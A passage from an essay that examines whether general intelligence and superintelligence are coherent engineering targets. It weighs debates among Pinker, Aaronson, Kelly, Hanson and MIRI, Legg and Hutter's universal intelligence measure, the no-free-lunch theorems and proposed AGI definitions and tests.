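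We can work out roughly how much this matters. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the time that research takes now goes on waiting for the world, and the rest goes on thinking that a machine can do $s$ times faster. Then research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}.$$

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If scientists worked 1,000 times faster, science would go only about twice as fast if half the time is spent waiting, and about 91 times as fast if 1 per cent is. Pinker is therefore right that science would not speed up a thousandfold, but the shortfall depends heavily on the field. Mateus Araújo, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, pointed out that special relativity needed only Newtonian mechanics and the classical theory of electromagnetism, which he dates to 1862. A fast enough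 thinker might have found it 43 years earlier.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, had already disputed Davis's claim in his review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that running faster only saves time. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that saving time is exactly what worries Bostrom. A small community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. But if just 1 per cent of the work consists of waiting, the speed-up falls from a million to a hundred, and the hour yields about four days of progress. MIRI concedes in a footnote that building a particle accelerator could hold an AI up more than its thinking speed does.

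The formula is probably too pessimistic, since faster thinkers could shrink $w$ by choosing better experiments or running more of them at once. Even a hundredfold increase would be enormous, though. The objection also concerns how much a superintelligence could do, not whether the term "superintelligence" means anything.

### Superman and the general-purpose computer

In the second exchange, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker puts his case differently. He says people can define superintelligence, just as they can define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle, and could even recognise it if they saw it. But he says that doesn't make it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable".

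He compares general intelligence to "superpower". Anyone can list Superman's powers, such as flight, X-ray vision, cold breath and near-invulnerability, and would recognize him on sight. That doesn't mean that a physiology called "superpower" produces them all, or that anabolic steroids, which increase speed and strength, could produce them in a large enough dose. We will have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each based on its own technology, and the word "superpower" won't help anyone understand them.

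Aaronson replies that Pinker has run two questions together: whether we could recognise something, and whether anyone could build it. He uses "coherent" only for the former. The distinction sorts the examples in the debate fairly well:

| Example | Could we recognise it? | Could anyone build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Square circle | No | No |
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | No, given known physics |
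| Superman | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| General-purpose computer, as imagined in 1850 | Yes | Yes, about a century later |
| Einstein at a thousand times normal speed | Yes | Yes in principle, if thinking is computation |

Pinker rejected recognition as a test because someone could just as well claim that they'd recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and every point on it would be the same distance from the centre. Aaronson replied with the example of a boss who wants a square circle on his desk by tomorrow morning. The employee would have to ask what the boss would accept, and the request would be incoherent until the boss explained. Whether the person given the task can tell what would be accepted is a decent rough test of coherence. It's close to the one that the Army's specification passed, since a bidder in 1907 knew exactly what the Army would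 accept.

Aaronson suggests that "superintelligence" could mean a mind as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. Most people could probably recognise such a mind if they met it, but a builder would still want to know how to measure the gap.

Pinker expects that we'll never meet a Superman because people imagined his powers without understanding how things work. That is a good reason to expect that the powers have no common cause. If the abilities that make up intelligence have no shared mechanism either, each one needs its own project, and success at one is a poor guide to how hard the next will be. The superpower comparison therefore supports a claim about difficulty. It doesn't show that superintelligence is incoherent, because everyone can recognise Superman. It also doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, because engineers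 can combine abilities that have no common cause. An aircraft with an X-ray scanner on board already has two of Superman's powers.

Aaronson counters by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one "superpower" could provide them all. One mechanism can provide them all because they are all ways of processing symbols, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, given the right program, can carry out any procedure that other machines of its kind can. The sceptic's argument has the same form as Pinker's and leads to a false conclusion, so arguments of that form aren't reliable.

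Still, this shows only that intelligence might have a common mechanism. Pinker could use the example to support his own view, because a computer can't do anything on the list without software. People wrote the music player and the calendar separately, over decades, and finishing one didn't give them the other, so in that respect a smartphone is a collection of gadgets. Aaronson concedes that the sceptic would have been right to warn computer designers how long the work would take, and wrong only to call the device incoherent.

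He also picked a prediction that came true. Pinker's counterexample is the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people in the 1960s expected but never got. It is physically possible, but it would be very hard to build and of doubtful use to anyone. Pinker adds that even driving, which has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in the output, had taken longer to automate than he expected. These arguments are about difficulty and cost, and Aaronson says that much of the remaining disagreement is about the timescale.

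### No single scale, and no best at everything

Kelly draws partly on animals to argue that intelligence has no single scale. If it had one, he writes, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but there is no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. He attributes the idea of a single scale to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, though every species alive today, including bacteria, has gone through the same three billion years of successful reproduction.

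This is a good argument against ranking every mind on one line, but the case for superintelligence doesn't need such a ranking. MIRI quotes a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't use the word "intelligence". In this version, people may be able to create systems that program better than people do, those systems may create still better programmers, and programming ability may go along with various specific reasoning abilities, which would then improve too. The argument depends on whether these abilities rise together. MIRI lists this among the open questions, and someone who shares Kelly's view of the mind as a bundle of separate modes will expect many of the abilities to lag behind.

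Kelly's other argument is that engineers always face trade-offs. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes, so a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. Suppose a person has 10 units of some resource, such as neurons or hours of practice, and uses one on each of ten tasks, and that whoever puts more units into a task does it better. A machine with 100 units can put ten into each task and beat the person at all of them. A second machine that puts all 100 units into chess will beat the first at chess.

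The trade-off is real, and a general machine loses to a specialist with the same resources. But this doesn't support Kelly's conclusion that no single entity will outperform people at everything they do, because the person had only 10 units and a machine might have more. Princeton CITP argues more broadly that all five of the "heresies" in Kelly's essay could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform us. To rule out such a machine, Kelly would have to show that machines can't have far more resources than brains, or that some abilities interfere with each other no matter how many resources are available.

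Computer scientists hold that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, but Kelly points out that this is true only if memory and time are unlimited. In real time, he argues, equivalent thinking needs equivalent material, so very human-like thought would need something like wet brain tissue. If that were true, Aaronson couldn't speed up his Einstein. Kelly is right that an imitation can run far slower than the original, but two computer chips of quite different design can run the same chess program at similar speeds, so equivalent material can't be a strict requirement. Whether chips could run a brain simulation quickly depends on how much computation it needs.

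Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. He gives no evidence that it is, and this seems unlikely, at least for speed. MIRI cites Bostrom's observation that light travels more than a million times faster than signals in nerves.

### A theory of "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in *The Betterness Explosion*, a June 2011 post. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is "pretty much" a comprehensive theory of betterness. He thinks such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power. Nobody expects a single discovery to make everything better, and if "intelligent" is about as broad a word as "better", nobody should expect one to make minds better at everything.

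The commenter thought the comparison was a non sequitur. Nothing that makes a better cup of tea also makes a better car or a better girlfriend, the commenter argued, so a general theory of betterness isn't even a concept. The commenter found it perfectly reasonable, though, to think that some mechanism supports all kinds of intelligent behaviour and that people could improve it. Hanson and the commenter agree that there is no single mechanism worth improving to make everything better. They disagree about whether there is one for intelligence. The commenter asserts that there could be, but gives no evidence that there is.

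AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. This is a claim about how minds work, and it could be false. If it is true, AGI is still a coherent concept and people could still build it, but only one tool at a time.

Another commenter on Overcoming Bias thought a builder would not need a theory. Given something like a brain in software, engineers could add a batch of neurons, see whether it ran mazes better, and keep whatever worked. Aircraft designers and animal breeders have made plenty of progress by trial and error. But trial and error requires a way to score each trial. Mazes can be used to score maze-running, but the critics say there is no such score for general intelligence.

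MIRI defends the use of vague quantities with a story about a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago. He notices that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones, and he predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. Nobody could have measured that quantity, which combines several different things, but the merchant would still have had a better idea of the future than neighbours who expected everything to stay the same. The argument is fair but limited, because MIRI chose the merchant knowing how things turned out. A neighbour who made the same forecast about the power of divination would have used an equally vague quantity and been wrong.

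### The falcon, the whale and the map

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI respond to this objection in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book about AI. They argue that the concept is meaningful. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but neither would survive the other's dive. People have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

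Yudkowsky and Soares take an aircraft that is faster than a bird as evidence about the people who designed it, whereas in the machine analogy it is evidence about machines. An aircraft can't do a submarine's job, just as Kelly would expect, but one species designed both. The example also fits Pinker's definition of intelligence, because flying fast and diving deep are different goals in different environments, and the same kind of mind found ways to achieve both.

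The argument that human minds are general credits the individual with what millions of people did over centuries, with written records and many failures. No one person could build a submarine from nothing, and Einstein alone could not have produced the Standard Model. Perhaps it is a society of people with tools that is general, in which case the machine counterpart might be a large collection of systems. But falcons have never built up anything comparable, so individual human minds must have something that falcons lack, even if it is mostly a talent for learning from one another.

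Yudkowsky and Soares say that generality comes in degrees. They don't claim that people can do everything, and they mention that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs. Deep Blue could play only chess. After DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess, and If Anyone Builds It adds that the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games. None of these programs could fetch milk from the store. The chess result poses a problem for Kelly's argument, because a more general method beat programs designed specifically for chess. But the method still had to train a separate player for each game, and each of those players was as narrow as earlier programs.

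They would judge generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it already knows. Suppose Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic, and even lay out streets for another town. If the town has 20 places worth visiting, Alice would have to memorise 190 routes, one for each pair, to match the map. This suggests how a single mechanism could serve many goals, which the "betterness" comparison makes seem unlikely. It doesn't show that most of human intelligence works like a map, and Hanson could reply that a map of one town is itself a fairly specific tool.

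Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They say that a more general intelligence predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they cannot measure how wide a range is, and they admit in If Anyone Builds It that this is unsatisfying. They can still call AlphaGo's method more general than Deep Blue's, since variants of it learned chess and several other games. But whether a system that can learn any language in a week is more general than one that can learn to tidy any house depends on how the tasks are weighted, as does the choice between ship and aircraft.

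## What the theorems about general problem-solvers show

Yudkowsky and Soares could not measure how wide a range of environments is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, get around this by including every environment that a computer could simulate and giving each one a weight that depends on how long its description is. They started from ten expert definitions of human intelligence and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

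$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The symbols mean:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
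- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment (its Kolmogorov complexity). The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent can work out the goal from the rewards without being told, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. This also addresses Pinker's point that something outside the system has to supply its goals, since every environment comes with a goal.

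The weights follow a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an IQ test would count 58 as wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The objection is fair, because logic doesn't guarantee that the world is simple. Still, nobody can give infinitely many environments the same positive weight and get a finite total, so anyone who rejects these weights needs to propose other unequal ones.

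The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because it is useless outside chess and chess has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation scores higher. A version that remembers one step further back does better again, and so does one that also plans two steps ahead. (It will climb a playground slide, which pays nothing, for the larger reward of sliding down.)

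Tasks in the human range get almost no weight, however. Suppose the shortest description of chess is 1,000 bits longer than that of the coin game. Chess then counts for about $10^{301}$ times less than the coin game, and drafting a contract or nursing a patient would presumably count for less still. An agent could fail at all of these and barely lower its score. With weights this small, the formula doesn't require success in any particular complex environment, though Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must do reasonably well in many of them. They also don't know how people would score. The brain is quite specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as a person.

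### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each step it does the following:

1. It starts from the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ for every environment it might be in.
2. It adjusts those weights to fit everything it has observed so far.
3. For each action it could take, it works through every way that the interaction could continue.
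4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI. Step 1 requires $K$, and no program can calculate $K$ in every case. To be sure that a description is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those never stop running, and there is no general way to tell which. Even if we could calculate $K$, step 3 would be impractical. With only two actions and two possible responses, looking 20 steps ahead means going through $4^{20}$ (about a trillion) possible histories.

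AIXI is also an odd ideal for a machine meant to do a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth do better there than AIXI does, and that you wouldn't want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but that would matter little to its passengers.

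### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine it runs on, but for many purposes the difference hardly matters. If a program of $c$ bits lets one machine imitate another, switching to the imitating machine adds at most $c$ bits to a description of any length. When the task is to predict a sequence, changing the machine therefore changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could also change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

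Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Suppose an AIXI built for one reference machine starts with "left". In one possible environment, starting with "left" means no reward ever again, and starting with anything else means full reward forever. Another reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all the others together the remaining 0.001. Measured on that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.999. The weight of each of the other environments has fallen by a factor of 1,000, which is equivalent to adding about ten bits to its description.

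The same trick can also raise an agent's score. Leike and Hutter can take any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, and find a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible.

Ten bits would be a trivial handicap for a predictor, because it gets the right answer after every guess and soon recovers. An agent, however, learns only the effects of the actions it takes, and one bad action may be irreversible. If AIXI's prior makes it nearly certain that every unfamiliar action is fatal, it will never try one, so it will never get the evidence that would correct the prior.

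Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and a sensible tester would refuse to use a computer with a trap built in. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. One proposal was to find a stable average over all machines, weighted by how easily they simulate one another, but no such average exists. Another is to require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Every machine people would actually pick may well give nearly the same ranking of capable agents, as Legg and Hutter expected, but someone still has to choose the weights, as the sender of the cargo did.

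We can't avoid weights by looking for an agent that is at least as good as its rivals everywhere, as major-league centre fielders are at every part of their job. Leike and Hutter prove that no such agent exists when the comparison covers all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does at some point and punishes any agent that does otherwise. The baseball argument therefore needs a restricted list of environments.

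### Universal intelligence as a target

An engineering target needs a measured quantity, test conditions, a threshold and a way to recognise partial progress. Unlike most definitions of intelligence, universal intelligence gives an exactly defined quantity, but nobody can calculate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the value but never finish calculating it, and says this makes it hard to build a practical test.

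To test an agent, Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs, treating each one as an environment, and weighting the agent's results. They would replace $K$ with a computable measure that also takes running time into account. The tester would still have to choose a reference machine, and that choice might determine which agent wins. There is also no threshold score. The human score would be a natural threshold, but nobody knows it, and it would vary with the reference machine. Partial progress is easy to see among the table-keeping learners, because each extends the last. Legg and Hutter admit that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to prove which scores higher.

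They reply that a definition can be exact without being a practical test. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a random sequence, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so in practice people run a few statistical tests. This is a good defence of universal intelligence as a definition, but an engineering target also needs a test that can be carried out, as the Army did when it bought an aeroplane.

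Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition for another reason. They say it isn't feasible, because strong performance across all computable environments would take infinite resources. This seems wrong. Leike and Hutter use a version that gives later rewards less weight, and they prove that a long enough finite table of AIXI's early moves would score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. The obstacle is that nobody can work out which moves the table should contain.

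### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, probably the best-known mathematical argument against general problem-solvers. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on the rest. Suppose an algorithm $a$ looks for a good value of an unknown function $f$ by checking $m$ different inputs, and let $d$ be the list of values it finds. Then for any two algorithms,

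$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. If all functions count equally, the two algorithms get the same results on average, however we score them.

A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. In the version given in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), every learning algorithm has a given level of error in the same number of possible situations. The theorem requires counting errors only on cases the learner hasn't seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares this restriction to the rule that a search may not check the same point twice. In *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian trace all the versions to the same basic insight, which a tiny example can show.

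With two inputs, A and B, and a yes-or-no answer for each, there are four possible functions. A learner sees the answer for A and has to predict the answer for B, so it has only four rules to choose from.

| Answers for A, B | "Same as A" | "Opposite of A" | "Always yes" | "Always no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| no, no | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| yes, no | wrong | right | wrong | right |
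| no, yes | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Success if all four are equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success if the first two have 40% each and the others 10% each | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Every rule is right on two of the four functions. Once the learner has seen a yes for A, two functions remain, and they disagree about B. More data wouldn't help, because with 20 inputs there are over a million functions, and a learner that has seen 19 answers is still left with two that disagree about the last. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists, and identifies the problem as weighting all functions equally, which makes the examples a learner has seen worthless as evidence about the next one.

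The last row of the table shows a world where things tend to be alike. The functions that give the same answer twice now have a weight of 40 per cent each, so "same as A" is right 80 per cent of the time. The unchanged rule does well because it suits this world. If we swapped the weights, it would be right only 20 per cent of the time.

Unequal weights don't help with every task. Someone searching for a yes, and deciding whether to look at A or B first, gains nothing from these particular weights, because a yes is equally likely at A and B. The searcher would need a different regularity, such as a yes being more likely at A than at B.

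### Structure that different problems share

The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how far the world is from the case where all functions are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that it is very far. If we pick a long string of bits at random, the chance that any program could shorten it by even ten bits is at most 1 in 512, so nearly all possible data are patternless. Real data can be compressed far more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the correct labels in a range of data sets, and most of the compressed files were much shorter than a plain list of the labels, even with the size of the network included.

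Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the labels even though neighbouring cells in such tables have no spatial relation, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph. The researchers could also prove limits on the error that accounted for most of this performance. Their explanation is that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns of many kinds, and that data from very different fields contain such patterns. Even language models with random, untrained settings were biased toward simple number sequences.

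This is good evidence that different fields don't each need their own learning algorithm. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because these were prediction tasks with known answers, using data that somebody had thought worth collecting, and predicting airline delays better than chance is much easier than running an airline.

Another version of the theorem doesn't depend on equal weights. For every learner, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. So no learner can be the best at everything, even in a very orderly world, which agrees with Kelly's point about trade-offs. But the task a learner does badly on may never come up in practice.

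The theorem doesn't rule out universal intelligence either. When a critic used it against Legg and Hutter, they replied that it doesn't apply because their formula gives environments unequal weights. It also can't rule out AGI in the sense of competence over the human range, because people are learners too and they have that competence. The theorem does establish that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world. It doesn't establish how narrow those assumptions have to be, and Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that merely assuming simple patterns are common helps a great deal.

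### LeCun, Hassabis and the limits of the brain

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued over whether human intelligence is general, a dispute that draws on the same theory. According to The Decoder, LeCun said people are bad at chess because the brain lacks the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves.

Hassabis agreed that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning. But he argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable, because brains, like AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data), are approximate Turing machines. He was also impressed that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with him.

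In their 2026 reply, Goldfeder and colleagues say they aren't confusing general with universal intelligence, because people have neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately universal in Turing's sense, and argue that if they were, people could still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

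A brain can indeed represent only a sliver of all possible functions. A function that turns 60 yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no needs $2^{60}$ bits, or about $10^{18}$, to write out in full. If a brain could store $10^{15}$ bits (a generous, illustrative figure), it could represent only a vanishingly small share of these functions. But a computer with a thousand times as much memory would have the same trouble with 70 inputs, so this can't be what makes people less general than machines. Almost all of these functions are also patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. Counting them gives each one equal weight, which is the assumption that made learning impossible in the example with A and B.

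Turing universality is not enough to support Hassabis's argument. It means that a machine can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory and time. If a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move, a person could follow the same steps with pencil and paper, but at one step per second this would take about 32 years. A cheap programmable calculator would also be universal if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks it has general intelligence.

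Universality also leaves open how the machine gets its program. With unlimited time, it could try programs one by one until one fitted the data, but this is Pinker's blind search again, and finding a 100-bit program could take $10^{30}$ attempts. Hassabis's claim that brains can *learn* anything computable is much stronger than the claim that they can run any program.

His better evidence is chess, science and the 747. They show that human abilities extend well beyond what our ancestors needed, which is hard to explain if the brain is just a set of tools for finding food and avoiding lions. But they can't show what fraction of all possible problems people can solve, because anything people have invented is, by definition, within human reach. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly complain that people define generality in human terms and then treat themselves as the model of it. That is a fair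 objection to the word "general", but it barely weakens the machine analogy, which concludes only that machines will surpass people at what people do.

Goldfeder and colleagues have two further arguments about resources. One is that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give each task almost nothing. This isn't the no-free-lunch theorem, and it holds only if work on one task never helps with another. They accept elsewhere that training on several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure and reduce it when they compete. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens. The human range of tasks is also not infinite in any relevant sense, since a person has to cover it in one lifetime.

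The other argument is that planning quickly becomes intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect broad competence to take few resources. That's true, but worst-case results are about the hardest problems of a given type. A specialist that has to solve those problems faces the same difficulty, and people plan weddings and build factories without solving the worst case. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that planning can still be possible in practice. An engineer needs to know how much memory, time and data it takes to cover the human range, and neither theorem gives a figure. An individual brain covers a good part of that range on about 20 watts and a few decades of experience, but nobody knows how much of it a machine of a different design could cover with the same power and experience.

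## Attempts to write a specification and a test

One way to specify AGI is to list the range of tasks humans can do, decide how to test a machine on it, and set a pass mark. Several groups have tried this since 2018. The US Army's aeroplane specification, which set a quantity to measure, test conditions and a threshold, is a fair standard for judging their attempts.

OpenAI made the shortest attempt, describing AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The quantity to be measured is presumably performance at paid work, but OpenAI gives no test conditions and doesn't say whether the machine must outperform an average worker or the best one. The threshold, "most", is also unclear, because work could be counted by hours or by wages. If a machine outperformed people at jobs that take up 60 per cent of all working hours but earn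 only 40 per cent of all wages, it would meet the threshold only if work were counted by hours.

Automation also moves the threshold. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, each worth one unit, and a machine passes the test by beating people at six of them. Once those six are automated, competition cuts their price to a tenth, so they are worth 0.6 units out of a total of 4.6, or 13 per cent, and the same machine fails. Statisticians who compile price indices handle this problem by fixing a base year, and OpenAI could do the same. With a base year, a list of occupations and a reference worker, its definition would be a decent engineering target.

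### Skill, or the speed of acquiring it

A machine may have a skill because it learned quickly or because its builders put the skill there. François Chollet, an AI researcher, wanted a definition that would separate these cases. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, from 2019, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. (Priors here are whatever the system knew at the start, not probabilities.)

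Suppose two chess programs reach the same rating, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after 100 million. By Chollet's definition, the program that needed 1,000 games is more intelligent, even though an opponent couldn't tell them apart. Playing equally well counts little toward a program's intelligence if the skill comes from opening theory that its programmers built in.

A tester who applies this definition has to know what knowledge a system started with and how much practice it had. This is easy to establish for a chess program trained from scratch, but very hard for a language model trained on much of the web, because that text may include something close to the test. Testers therefore mostly have to make up problems that nobody has published.

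The definition yields a score but no pass mark. Chollet has since suggested one, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote. He says AGI will have arrived when it becomes "outright impossible" to create tests that are easy for people and impossible for AI. A single such test is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived, but it is harder to show that it has, because people who can't think of a test this year may think of one next year.

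### Levels and domains

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on both how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The performance grades are mostly percentiles. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. According to *AGI Defined*, a short summary of the proposal, Morris and colleagues considered the large multimodal models of the time "emerging AGI", one grade below competent. A percentile is a good pass mark because anyone can check it by testing enough people, but it has to be measured on a particular task, and they left the list of tasks to later work.

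*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test scores. The theory puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The test covers ten domains drawn from the theory, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

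| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning that neither could retain new information from one day to the next. In one sample task, a user asks for a summary of the ending of a novel draft from the day before. Both models are now old, so the scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current AI.

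Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give sample questions, but they don't fix a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exam, but it also means two graders can reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. The Army's test of its aeroplane left less room for opinion because the Army timed the flight over a measured course.

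The ten domains have equal weight, but the tasks within them vary in weight. Speech recognition is worth four points, while planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth one each. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable.

The list of domains is also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones. They want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability. A system with no body that was perfect at every mental task would therefore be AGI to Hendrycks and colleagues but score 50 per cent under the LAPITHS formula.

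Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities, and they warn against "capability contortions", where a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model without lasting memory can reread a whole codebase every time it answers, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. But fixed wings are also a contortion, since they make up for an airplane's inability to flap, and the Army accepted them. The argument is stronger when it turns to results. They say that rereading is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a test made of such tasks would expose the problem directly, and a system that passed it by rereading would have met the specification.

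*AI Evaluation* (2014) also identifies a drawback of testing abilities at all, which is that "we no longer have a clear definition of the task(s)". The Army's officers could watch a machine fly, but nobody can observe working memory directly, so testers infer it from tasks that seem to depend on it. A task that isolates working memory in people may not isolate it in a machine.

### One profile, several totals

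Suppose two systems take tests in ten domains. System A scores 100 in eight of them and 10 in the other two. System B scores 75 in all ten. Most of the usual ways to combine the scores $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$ are versions of the power mean,

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

in which a smaller $p$ gives low scores more influence. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. As $p$ falls without limit, it becomes the minimum.

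| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p=1$) | 82 | 75 |
| Geometric mean ($p\to 0$) | 63 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 36 | 75 |
| Minimum ($p\to-\infty$) | 10 | 75 |

A leads on the arithmetic mean, and B leads on the others. They tie when $p$ is about 0.53. Weights can also change the winner. With equal weights, A's two weak domains make up 20 per cent of the total. If they made up more than 28 per cent, B would win even on the arithmetic mean.

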